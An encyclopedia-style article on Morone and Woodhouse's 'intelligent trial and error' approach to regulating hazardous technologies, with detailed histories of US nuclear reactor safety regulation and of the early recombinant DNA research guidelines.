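# Intelligent trial and error as a strategy for averting technological catastrophe

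## When errors are certain and some cannot be afforded

Intelligent trial and error is an approach to regulating technologies whose dangers nobody can fully foresee. Regulators who follow it assume they will make mistakes, so they guard in advance against the worst results, test for the gravest dangers, watch what happens, and tighten or loosen the rules as evidence comes in. The approach grew out of American political science in the 1980s. Its main source is a study of five hazards: toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research (splicing genetic material from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer, and the greenhouse effect.

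In that study, *Averting Catastrophe*, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse (1988) tried to explain why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite close calls. Both men had worked at Yale for the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and his theory of decision making underlies most of their argument. When the University of California Press first published the book in 1986, readers had the Chernobyl reactor accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger fresh in mind, as William Lowrance remarked in his review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*. Less than two years before, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed several thousand people, but nothing on that scale had happened in the United States.

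Morone and Woodhouse considered four explanations for the country's good record. The country might have been lucky. Chemicals already in use might still cause cancers that had not yet appeared. Officials might have improvised a way out of each danger without carrying lessons from one to the next. Or the record might have come from a deliberate process for monitoring and reducing risks, which others could learn and repeat. They explored this last possibility by writing a regulatory history of each hazard and interviewing about thirty people at federal agencies, interest groups, congressional offices and other organizations. They had expected to find that the United States had handled the hazards badly, but reported finding "a surprisingly intelligent process" instead. They still thought that luck, delayed harm, makeshift solutions and sensible strategy each accounted for part of the record.

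They defined a severe threat as one that could kill thousands of people a year, rather than tens or hundreds. They counted only physical harm to people and the environment, which excluded unemployment caused by industrial robots and moral objections to new medical procedures. They considered only unintended harm, and left out military technologies, although they thought the potential for catastrophe there was almost surely greater. The book covers one country, and it sets aside lobbying, litigation and shifts in public opinion as short-term matters. Because of these exclusions, it contains no evidence about technologies whose users mean to do damage, and it describes sensible rules better than it explains why anybody adopted them.

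### The ordinary loop

Trial and error, as political scientists study it, is a loop in which officials establish a policy, observe its effects, try to correct the undesired ones, observe the new outcome, and correct again. In monetary policy, for example, a central bank sets a target for the money supply, finds that the supply has overshot it, adjusts, and checks again. Officials don't have to know at the start whether the first setting was right. But the country must be able to bear their mistakes, and officials must get feedback, or information that a policy is causing harm, soon enough to act on it.

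Lindblom gave the classic argument for working this way in a 1959 article, "The Science of Muddling Through". He contrasted a "root" method, in which officials define their objectives and evaluate every option against them, with a "branch" method, in which they build outward from the present situation by small degrees. The economist John Kay quotes his verdict that "the root method is in fact not usable for complex policy questions". Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains that analyzing every option takes more time and resources than busy administrators have. Morone and Woodhouse add that a complete analysis would also require a way to predict the consequences of each option and a consistent ranking of everything people value. Small steps are a substitute for that knowledge, because a small change usually brings a small mistake, which the next change can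 repair. Lindblom applied this theory, called incrementalism, to whole democracies as well as to single officials. Dotson (2025), in *Who Needs What Public Interest Technology?*, recalls his example of a busy crosswalk, where hundreds of people with different destinations avoid collisions by reacting to one another, with no one directing them.

### Four features that defeat it

Some hazards lack the conditions that make the loop work. Morone and Woodhouse name four features of environmental risks that cause the difficulty.

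One difficulty is scale, because a "trial" in environmental policy can expose a very large area, sometimes the entire globe, and an error could then cause something like a cancer epidemic. Lindblom's strategy of taking small steps is hard to follow when even the smallest available trial involves billions of people.

Some harm is also irreversible. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover, and an extinct species does not come back. Officials may see such an error clearly and still be unable to correct it.

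Feedback can also come very late. Persuasive evidence of harm from DDT, once a widely used insecticide, took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer. Meanwhile, damage builds up and becomes harder to remedy, because physical and social processes have momentum. Morone and Woodhouse quote a group of global modelers who argued that a policy change made soon achieves more, with less effort, than the same change made later.

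Finally, there are too many hazards to watch. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals commercially when the book appeared, and regulators who took them one at a time would neglect most of them. Starting with the most dangerous would require a ranking, but professional risk assessors had pointed out that the information for one did not exist and that collecting it might itself overwhelm the regulatory system.

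These four problems make one another worse. If a chemical's effects take twenty-five years to appear and most of the population uses it, a generation will have absorbed it before anyone corrects the mistake. With sixty thousand other chemicals on the market, there may be nobody looking for the effects.

Morone and Woodhouse reject two ways of trying to prevent every error. The political scientist Todd LaPorte had argued for the first, saying that regulators of many risky technologies must strive for freedom from error, which air traffic control has nearly achieved. Morone and Woodhouse reply that air traffic control is a special case, with nearly complete information and only a limited number of ways to go wrong. In the five cases they studied, the possible errors were too uncertain at the outset for anyone to prevent them all. The second way is to analyze the problem exhaustively before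 acting, but that requires the very knowledge that is missing. So errors will happen, and some could be catastrophic.

### Five strategies and the system they form

Morone and Woodhouse found regulators using five strategies to cope with this predicament, though seldom all of them at once and seldom thoroughly.

1. Protect against the possible hazard. Officials can intervene anywhere along the chain that leads from an error to a disaster. At one end they ban the technology; at the other they let the accident happen and reduce its effects. A ban is usually impractical and mitigation usually incomplete, so most protection lies in between. It includes limits on use, containment (keeping the effects of an accident inside a boundary), and designs that stop an error from growing into an accident.
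2. Proceed cautiously. Since nobody knows at first how bad or how likely the harm is, officials prepare for the worst case instead of the likely one. They also decide who carries the burden of proof, that is, whether an activity counts as dangerous until somebody shows it to be safe, or as safe until somebody shows it to be dangerous.
3. Test the risks. Experiments and simulations under controlled conditions can reveal a danger before the public meets it. Hazards differ greatly in how far they allow this. A laboratory can stage a worst case for an altered bacterium, but nobody can stage one for the atmosphere.
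4. Learn from experience. Officials monitor the mishaps that occur in spite of the precautions, and change the rules to prevent a repetition.
5. Set priorities. Officials choose which few of the many possible risks to test and monitor first.

Together, the strategies form a three-step system. Regulators first take conservative precautions against the possible hazard. They then reduce their uncertainty through prioritized testing and monitoring of experience. As they learn more, they revise the precautions, strengthening them if they discover new risks or find the known ones worse than they feared, and weakening them if the risks prove smaller.

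Protection comes first because it makes later mistakes survivable, which makes it tolerable to keep learning from experience. Testing provides earlier some of the feedback that would otherwise arrive after years of exposure. Setting priorities keeps the testing within what an agency can manage.

An agency has to be able to relax precautions when its tests rule out a danger and tighten them when it discovers that a danger is worse than expected. In the book's cases, American regulators gradually relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA research and gradually tightened those for nuclear power. Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the hazards themselves, since the risks of the DNA research were easier to contain and to test.

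None of the five cases followed the system completely. The regulation of recombinant DNA research came closest, and Morone and Woodhouse treat it as a model. Their three steps are therefore an idealization assembled from partial examples; no agency had set out to run them as a procedure. Regulators did worst at learning from experience. Too often they waited for an error to emerge before reacting, when they could have arranged beforehand for errors to get immediate attention.

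### What the system adds to Lindblom

In Lindblom's theory, nobody needs to pursue a strategy. Farmers, manufacturers, agencies and legislators each press their own interests and respond to one another, and policy gradually improves. Morone and Woodhouse observe that his decision makers can be, and perhaps even must be, unaware of the process. Similarly, in Herbert Simon's account of decisions inside organizations, training, procedure and structure steer people's choices whether or not they notice.

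The officials in the five cases could not rely on that, because waiting for errors to emerge might have meant waiting for a disaster. Some of them tried to alter trial and error itself by creating conditions in which mistakes would be survivable and informative, and they chose different protections for different hazards. Morone and Woodhouse recommend a similar approach for any problem too dangerous for trial and error. They advise changing the problem until it resembles an ordinary policy question that officials can work through by successive corrections, whereas most people, they write, want to abandon the method and fall back on analysis.

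Analysis has a role in this strategy, but a smaller one than its advocates usually want. In the recombinant DNA case, scientists used each test to narrow one specific uncertainty, not to settle for good whether the research was safe. The result helped officials decide whether to loosen or tighten a precaution slightly, and the scientists then tested the next presumed danger.

Officials may have acted less deliberately than the contrast with Lindblom suggests. Morone and Woodhouse write that officials created the conditions for learning "implicitly, and sometimes explicitly", but also that society had used the strategies without clearly perceiving that a repertoire was evolving. Both can be true if officials understood each precaution they took but not the general pattern. If so, the book goes beyond Lindblom mainly in its advice. Interested parties cannot adjust to a harm that none of them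 has noticed, so where the harm may be catastrophic, somebody has to put protections in place before the adjusting begins.

### The later name and the changing list

Morone and Woodhouse wrote of a "catastrophe-aversion system". The name "intelligent trial and error" came later, in stages. In 1988 Woodhouse published a chapter on "sophisticated trial-and-error" in decisions about risk. Woodhouse and Hamlett (1992), in *Decision Making About Biotechnology*, then applied the framework to the early commercialization of genetic engineering. They credited it to both Morone and Woodhouse's 1986 book and David Collingridge, a theorist of the control of technology. They also stressed that corrections have to come early because new technologies quickly gain economic, political and intellectual momentum.

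In the same years Woodhouse was defending incrementalism against critics who said that it lacked goals, favored the status quo, applied to few problems and undervalued analysis. He disputed these charges but conceded that no policy scholar had made a sustained attempt to explain how practitioners could get better at it. By 1993 he and Collingridge were using "intelligent trial-and-error" for an idea meant to supplement and sharpen Lindblom's, because "incrementalism" had acquired too many meanings to be of much use. That year Woodhouse also became Lindblom's co-author on *The Policy-Making Process*.

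The list of strategies changed along with the name. In *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey (2018) sets out a later version, which he credits to Woodhouse and traces to the 1986 book and the work with Lindblom. There are still five strategies, but they are now public deliberation, democratic decision making, prudence, preparation for learning from experience, and appropriate expertise. Most of the older list is still in the new one. Prudence covers initial precautions and allowance for worst cases, and adds gradual scale-up and designs that are easy to recall or alter. Preparation for learning covers testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, and adds incentives to correct errors. The burden of proof now comes under democratic decision making. Priority setting no longer appears as a strategy, while deliberation and expertise are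 new.

Garvey also turned the list into a scorecard. Each strategy has four questions, and an evaluator gives a technology one to five points on each of the twenty, then divides the total by 100 to get a percentage. The lowest possible grade is 20 percent. The grade measures how democratically a society governs a technology, not how well the society is protected against disaster, which was all Morone and Woodhouse had asked about.

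Later retellings tend to merge the two lists. In Stanford HAI's interview *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020), Garvey, a former student of Woodhouse's, says his adviser asked why catastrophe had been averted and found five strategies. The interview then treats public deliberation as one of them, although it is not among the five in the 1986 book.

In his doctoral thesis, *Averting a.i. catastrophe*, Garvey (2019) studied artificial intelligence as a whole. He sorted its risks into seven kinds, from military to existential, and used a twenty-point framework to look for barriers to governing them better. His 2018 paper had reported a preliminary finding that the pace of AI research discouraged stringent initial precautions and left organizations no time to respond to unintended consequences.

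## Guarding against the worst case: nuclear reactors

Nuclear power has given American regulators their longest experience of guarding against a worst case. Toxic chemicals mostly harm people one at a time, over many years and in many places, but a single reactor accident could endanger a large population at once. Nobody could run a controlled test of a full-scale accident, so regulators had to rely on protection from the start.

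Morone and Woodhouse divide the chain from error to catastrophe into five points of intervention.

| Point of intervention | What regulators do | Example for reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Ban the technology | License no reactors at all |
| Limit or selectively ban | Restrict the amount, size or location, or forbid the riskiest uses | Cap the size of reactors, or keep them out of cities |
| Stop errors from becoming hazards | Assume that parts and people will fail, and add margins, backups and emergency systems | Flood the core with emergency water when a cooling pipe breaks |
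| Contain | Keep the effects of an accident inside a boundary | Enclose the reactor in a gas-tight building |
| Mitigate | Accept that an accident may happen and reduce the harm | Build on remote sites, plan evacuations, hand out potassium iodide pills |

These measures require different kinds of knowledge. A regulator can ban reactors knowing only that their worst accident would be intolerable. Engineers can contain an accident without knowing how it would start, but they must know the upper limit of its effects. To stop errors from becoming hazards, they must know which errors can occur and how one leads to another. American regulators called this last approach "prevention", by which they meant preventing accidents, since they expected errors to happen. "Forgiving design" is a clearer name, because theَ design keeps errors from causing severe harm.

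### Distance, steel and backups

American regulators at first continued the wartime practice of keeping reactors away from people. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency in charge of nuclear energy, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee of outside scientists, first chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. The committee called for two concentric areas around each reactor. Nobody would live in the inner one, and at most ten thousand people would live in the outer one. A more powerful reactor needed larger areas, and the committee also considered the reactor's type and local weather, water and earthquakes.

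Under this policy, Argonne National Laboratory, just outside Chicago, soon lost a materials-testing reactor that the AEC had planned to build there. The reactor was about a tenth the size of the commercial reactors of the 1980s, but the committee ruled that it was too large for a site so close to a city. Argonne's director accepted this, saying that a country with so much land and money could afford to be very conservative about safety. He proposed a remote station for all early reactors, and in May 1949 the AEC approved one in the Idaho desert, about forty miles from the nearest city.

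The main exception was a reactor that scientists at General Electric's Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, near Schenectady, New York, wanted to build about ten miles from any heavily populated area. The committee disliked the site but feared that moving the project to Idaho might end the laboratory's reactor research and damage American leadership in atomic energy, so it reluctantly agreed that the site might be acceptable. The Knolls scientists then offered to enclose the facility in a gas-tight steel sphere strong enough to withstand a core explosion and the subsequent reactions of sodium with water and air. The AEC accepted, and containment, which began as a concession for building closer to people than the committee wanted, later became a major safety feature of every civilian plant.

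Neither distance nor containment could protect people from a nuclear submarine's reactor. The crew of sixty could not escape from it at sea, major ports were mostly in large cities, and a containment structure was impractical on board. Engineers therefore had to prevent accidents. They designed components for the worst believable conditions rather than average ones, and provided more than one way to perform every safety function. If one system failed to insert the control rods, which shut down the chain reaction, an independent system could insert them. They also imposed unusually strict standards for training, auditing and quality control.

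By the late 1950s the AEC required both approaches for commercial reactors on land. A plant needed two independent supplies of outside electricity, several cooling loops, backup pumps and an emergency system to put water into the core if normal cooling failed. It also needed a containment building. Meanwhile, remote sites were filling up with people, and sending power from them was expensive. Largely under pressure from the industry, the AEC began to let utilities build nearer to towns if they added other safeguards, although it kept an informal ban on reactors inside cities.

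### The maximum credible accident

As reactors were built closer to populated areas, public safety depended more on the containment building, and the AEC needed a way to decide how strong to make it. It based the decision on the "maximum credible accident". Analysts considered the sequences of events that could release radioactive material and set aside those they thought incredible, such as a failure of the steel pressure vessel that holds the core. They then calculated the most extreme consequences of the most severe remaining sequence. The AEC would license a reactor only if its design would keep the radiation from the public even in that case. For American reactors, one such accident was a sudden break in a main cooling pipe, followed by failure of the emergency cooling.

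In 1962 the AEC built this idea into its rule on reactor sites. *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the assumptions behind the rule. Analysts assumed that the core had melted and instantly released all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and 1 percent of its other solid material into the containment building, and that the building would hold.

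This spared regulators an endless argument over causes. Once they had agreed on which accidents were credible, they only had to ask whether a particular building on a particular site could withstand the worst one. The method was weak because it depended on their judgment of what was credible. Mounfield, writing on the siting of nuclear plants, notes that the industry commonly used the phrase until the Chernobyl disaster, and that its meaning varied with the type of reactor.

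### The turn of 1966–67

The method broke down when reactors grew. In the early 1960s, the largest operating reactor produced about 200 megawatts of electricity. Utilities ordered three reactors in 1963 that were two to three times more powerful than any in operation, seven in 1965 that were three to five times more powerful, and others in 1966 that were about six times more powerful. Morone and Woodhouse count twenty-one of the 1966 reactors, while Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, put that year's orders at twenty. Manufacturers were extrapolating far beyond their operating experience, which worried even some strong advocates of nuclear power.

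Size mattered because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, as its radioactive products decay. A bigger core produces more of this decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. If a large reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency system failed, the fuel might melt through the pressure vessel and then through the concrete floor, an accident that became known as the "China syndrome". The molten fuel might also cause a steam or chemical explosion.

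The AEC's expert advisers pressed it to investigate, and a task force led by the reactor specialist William Ergen reported in October 1967. The task force considered a meltdown improbable and emergency cooling reliable, but conceded that the containment could fail if the cooling did. Walker and Wellock call this finding a milestone because the AEC had until then treated the containment building as an independent last line of defense.

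Engineers looked for ways to restore that defense. One manufacturer proposed a "core catcher", a water-cooled steel device under the pressure vessel. Others suggested larger buildings, double or triple shields, or systems for venting or igniting hydrogen. But nobody knew how a melted core would behave, and no single device could handle every possibility. A core catcher would do little about a dangerous rise in pressure. Most observers concluded that no practical system could guarantee containment in a large reactor.

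Limiting reactor size might have preserved the guarantee, but the AEC kept licensing large reactors and relied chiefly on preventing core melts. The AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, which Walker and Wellock consider incompatible with regulating it. Emergency cooling systems, which had previously needed to handle only fairly small leaks, now had to handle a complete break in the largest pipe. Plants added large tanks that would empty into the core automatically when the pressure fell, along with separate high-pressure and low-pressure pumps, each with its own backup.

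This change made regulation much harder, as Morone and Woodhouse explain. Regulators had previously needed only to set a limit on an accident's effects, but now they had to anticipate every credible cause, such as the pressure vessel failing, several supposedly independent safety systems failing together, or the turbine breaking up and hurling out pieces. Reactors were so complicated that someone could always think of another combination of failures, and nobody could prove that the list was complete. The NRC ordered one design change after another, which contributed to the rising cost of reactors.

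The AEC also had little experimental evidence that emergency cooling would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested it on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked its path, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. Walker and Wellock caution that the model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the experiment did not prove that real systems would fail. But it cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to predict how those systems would behave.

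By then the AEC had depended on emergency cooling for more than three years. It had given up a guarantee of containment before properly testing this replacement. It had also diverted money from research on the safety of existing reactor types to developing a new type, the fast breeder. When the results came in, it tried to keep them from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress.

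### Three Mile Island, error by error

The replacement faced its most severe American test on March 28, 1979, when a series of errors and failures led to an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor there had two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to a steam generator, where it boiled the water in the secondary loop. The steam then drove a turbine.

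1. Maintenance workers accidentally shut off the water to the secondary loop. The turbine and the chain reaction stopped automatically, as they should have, but the core still gave off decay heat.
2. Backup pumps started, but valves between them and the steam generators were closed. Morone and Woodhouse leave this out of their account. Rubin and Beckjord (1994), in *Three Mile Island*, attribute it to a human error in following procedures. The operators found and opened the valves early in the accident.
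3. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the primary loop, as its designers intended, but then stuck open. Cooling water began to boil away through it.
4. The instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed.
5. The emergency cooling system started automatically. Because a gauge showed the water level rising, the operators believed that the loop was nearly full, so they cut off the emergency water and began to drain the loop.
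6. Steam in the primary loop made the main pumps vibrate, and the operators switched them off. This removed another means of carrying heat away from the core.

The operators took more than two hours to realize that the valve was open. They closed it and sent emergency water back into the core, but by then part of the fuel had overheated and broken up. Most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the containment building. People living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1 percent of their yearly natural background radiation.

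The accident can be read as showing that forgiving design works. The public suffered almost no physical harm, even though maintenance workers, equipment, instruments and operators had all failed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by President Carter, expected the health effects to be negligible. It also thought that even after a complete meltdown, the building and the hard rock beneath it would probably have held most of the radioactivity.

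On the other reading, the accident discredited the strategy of prevention, because nobody had foreseen the sequence of events. Regulators had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a break in the largest pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive those could survive lesser ones. The stuck valve amounted to a small leak. According to the NRC history, it should have had milder consequences than a large break, but they became much worse because the operators misunderstood what was happening.

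By the 1970s, regulators still used the 1962 assumptions about material escaping from a melted core, but they had neglected the possibility that a melt would break the containment. Morone and Woodhouse therefore slightly overstate the change when they add that regulators had stopped considering core melts in licensing at all.

### What investigators found in the core

Both readings date from before anyone knew how badly the core was damaged. In 1979 many experts thought the accident had damaged the metal tubes around the fuel but done little to the fuel itself, and it took investigators about four years to discover the mistake. In 1986 a government scientist estimated that up to 70 percent of the material in the core had melted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates*. By 1987 researchers had established that at least 45 percent of the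 core, or 62 metric tons, had melted. About 19 metric tons had flowed to the bottom of the pressure vessel.

An international project then cut samples from the vessel to find out how close it had come to failing. Rubin and Beckjord report that one patch of its inner surface, about a meter across, had reached roughly 1,100°C and may have stayed that hot for half an hour. Analysts calculated that the vessel should have failed after the operators raised the pressure again, about five hours into the accident. It survived, probably because water seeped through cracks and gaps in the debris and cooled it faster than expected. The computer models of the time did not include that effect.

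These findings strengthen the case that the reactor could tolerate errors, since the containment held even though nearly half the core had melted. But they also make its success look less like a result of design, because Rubin and Beckjord describe the vessel as a previously unrecognized defense.

The findings also undercut some of the reassurance in *Averting Catastrophe*, which quotes an analysis concluding that restoring water by any means would have stopped the melting. The pool of molten material continued to grow for about 25 minutes after the water returned, because a solid crust kept the water out. Even with a wrecked reactor to examine, investigators took eight years to learn roughly how much of it had melted.

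### What changed after the accident

The reviews that followed recommended closer attention to operator error and minor malfunctions. These recommendations met little opposition because they fitted the existing strategy of prevention. Proposals to prepare for a core melt were more controversial. They included a return to remote sites, core catchers, filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment, evacuation plans, and potassium iodide pills, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

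The NRC adopted some of them. In 1980 it made a satisfactory emergency plan a condition of any new operating license, and gave existing plants until April 1981 to prepare one. It also required measures against hydrogen explosions, such as filling some containments with inert gas and installing igniters in others to burn off the hydrogen. But in 1985 it concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk and withdrew a broader proposal that might have required plants to withstand accidents beyond those in their original designs.

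The NRC also made it harder to impose new requirements on plants that already had permits. Under its "backfit rule", revised in 1988, it may order a change only if the change would substantially improve safety and the benefit justifies the cost. Exceptions include changes that a plant needs to reach adequate protection. The rule guards against endless modification, but it can also make it difficult to add a precaution left out of the original design.

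### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is the simplest argument for containment. A surge of power blew apart a Soviet reactor that had no containment building of the American kind. The press account *After the Meltdown* points out that the explosion destroyed the reactor building, whereas the containment at Three Mile Island remained intact. The comparison does not prove that an American containment building would have withstood the same explosion. The Soviet reactor was a different type, in which power could rise sharply as the cooling water boiled away.

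The reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan did have containments, so their failure tested the designers' judgment about which accidents were credible. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck, followed by a tsunami more than 45 feet high. The water rose far above what the plant's defenses could withstand and knocked out the power for cooling several reactors at once. Three cores melted, hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped. Redundant equipment protects a plant when failures are independent, but the flood disabled the main systems and their backups together.

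American experts had raised part of this problem decades earlier. After Three Mile Island, the NRC's independent safety advisers asked it to reconsider whether a serious release from one reactor would prevent workers from keeping neighboring reactors safe. In 2011 an NRC task force was still recommending rules for accidents involving several reactors at one site. In 1989 the agency had encouraged owners of one American reactor type to install stronger containment vents, but did not order all of them to do so. Most of the reactors at Fukushima had the same type of containment.

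The task force found no imminent danger at American plants but made twelve recommendations, which the NRC's history sets out. The agency then ordered plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool after an event more severe than they were designed to withstand, and to install better instruments in their spent fuel pools. It required reliable vents on the two containment types it considered most vulnerable. It also made owners inspect their plants' flood and earthquake defenses and recalculate both hazards.

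The NRC declined to go further on several points. In 2014 it decided against requiring plants to move spent fuel from pools to dry storage sooner. In 2015 it ended work on a rule that could have required filters on the vents. In 2019 a divided Commission removed from its final rule a requirement to protect the new emergency equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes, and left such upgrades to be decided plant by plant.

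The response was therefore uneven. American plants gained equipment for accidents that regulators had not specifically foreseen. This was a return to the 1950s approach of assuming that something has gone badly wrong and asking what would still limit the harm. But the NRC did not require every plant to redesign its protection against the larger natural hazards identified in the new calculations.

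### Licensing reform since 2024

Since 2024, American policy has moved toward quicker and more flexible licensing. That year's ADVANCE Act directed the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 went further and told the agency to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (quoted in K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

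One major result is Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that the NRC approved on March 25, 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), Congress ordered the rules in 2019 and set a deadline of the end of 2027, so the agency finished more than a year early. The rules took effect on April 29, 2026, and applicants can use either them or the older licensing routes. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes the new rules as less prescriptive than the older ones and easier to apply to reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water.

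In its announcement, the NRC said Part 53 would make licensing faster, simpler and cheaper while continuing to put safety first. Developers can complete licensing in stages, and they get more freedom in design and operation if their risk analyses support it. The agency has also proposed letting applicants use earlier design approvals and tests by the Department of Energy or the military, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* explains.

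There may be a good case for relaxing precautions for some new reactors. A small core produces less decay heat than a large one, so engineers might again be able to set a limit on its worst accident. The NRC has also learned from risk analysis that some of its older requirements contributed little to safety.

But the rules do not apply only to small reactors, and a risk analysis covers only the accidents that its analysts thought of. Regulators did not foresee the sequence of events at Three Mile Island, and Fukushima's designers did not prepare for a tsunami as high as the one that hit the plant. A new type of reactor has little or no operating history to show which accidents an analysis has missed. The case for relaxing its safeguards is therefore stronger when its designers can also show that people nearby would be safe after an accident nobody had foreseen.

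## Starting strict and relaxing with evidence: recombinant DNA research

The rules for recombinant DNA research started strict in 1976 and had been largely relaxed by 1982, while the rules for reactors grew tighter for decades. The biologists, like the reactor engineers, began by assuming the worst, but the biologists could then test how likely the worst case was.

A conservative start has three parts. Regulators assume the worst plausible hazard, even if they think it unlikely. They put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, so a suspicion of danger is enough to restrict an activity and only evidence of safety can lift the restriction. They also say in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the rule. Morone and Woodhouse discuss the first two parts under the heading of caution and treat revision as a later step. But unless regulators specify this evidence at the start,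 nobody knows what the people who want to proceed must show. Regulators may then keep an initial precaution (a protective rule imposed before anyone knows the size of the risk) out of habit, or drop it because the interested parties are tired of it.

### From a cancelled experiment to federal rules

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumors in animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might infect a laboratory worker, cause tumors in people and start an epidemic. Morone and Woodhouse write that Berg cancelled the experiment. But according to *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in reducing risk, his group built the combined molecule in 1972 and left out only the next step, putting it into the bacterium.

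Berg's decision to give up his experiment did not bind other scientists. By 1974 other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned to do the same experiment. That April Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT, and in July he and ten others published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself.

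The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that good research might suffer. They wanted the moratorium to last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they all observed it.

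About 150 scientists from fifteen countries then met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that "the standards of protection should be greater at the beginning" and should change as assessments of the risks changed. They sorted experiments into four grades of risk, from minimal to high, and matched each grade with a level of containment. They called these assignments interim and expected to raise or lower them with experience. The scientists agreed to keep deferring a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any containment then available.

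The statement specified some of the evidence that would loosen the rules. For example, work with certain viral DNA could move from moderate to low containment once safer host bacteria became available. On the larger question of whether the altered bacteria could harm the public, Berg and colleagues listed unknowns, such as how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory and whether added DNA would help or hinder them. They urged research on these questions but did not say what results would be reassuring enough.

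The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds biomedical research, turned the recommendations into rules. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference, and the NIH announced its guidelines on June 23, 1976, as Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organizers, recorded that autumn. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the government's own notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. At first they banned six classes of experiment:

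1. those that used more than ten liters of culture;
2. those that deliberately released altered organisms into the environment;
3. those that used DNA from certain disease-causing organisms;
4. those that used genes for toxins that harm vertebrates;
5. those that created certain plant pathogens;
6. those that gave drug resistance to disease-causing organisms.

The NIH could make an exception if a scientist demonstrated sufficient precautions. This put the burden of proof where a conservative start requires it.

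For everything else, the guidelines graded containment by hazard. Bernard Talbot's 1983 history, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment, from P1, where scientists worked as they would in a hospital's microbiology laboratory, to P4, where they worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory if the physical barriers failed. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and for riskier work scientists had to use versions weakened further.

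However, the original guidelines bound only research supported by the NIH (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but they did not cover private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the subject, several of which would have extended the guidelines to private companies, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Some states and cities, including New York State, Maryland and Berkeley, passed laws that made the guidelines mandatory.

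### What the risk studies found

By 1978 scientists had named at least sixteen kinds of risk, too many to study at once. They concentrated on K-12, because most experiments used it, and on the most serious outcomes. Most studies examined whether an altered organism could escape and establish itself, whether it could pass its new DNA to other organisms, and whether that DNA could make it dangerous.

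Many scientists thought that bacteria would most likely escape inside a laboratory worker who had swallowed some. In at least four sets of studies, researchers fed K-12 to volunteers, in amounts of up to ten billion organisms. All the bacteria died within a few days, and none left the body alive. In another study, researchers periodically tested the stool of sixty-four people who worked with K-12 and took only the standard precautions, and never found the strain in two years. Records of almost four thousand laboratory-acquired infections included only two from any type of *E. coli*, and neither patient had infected anyone else.

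In June 1977 experts on infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess this evidence. Their chairman wrote to the NIH that K-12 did not appear to implant in the human intestine. His summary in the published proceedings was more guarded. It listed conditions that can help bacteria settle in the gut, including antibiotic treatment, starvation and low stomach acid, and called for more experiments that took them into account. Antibiotic treatment was a realistic exception because laboratory workers sometimes take antibiotics. The NIH later set laboratory practices to guard against some of these dangers, although Morone and Woodhouse doubt that anyone could enforce them. Talbot reports only a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that added DNA could not make it cause disease.

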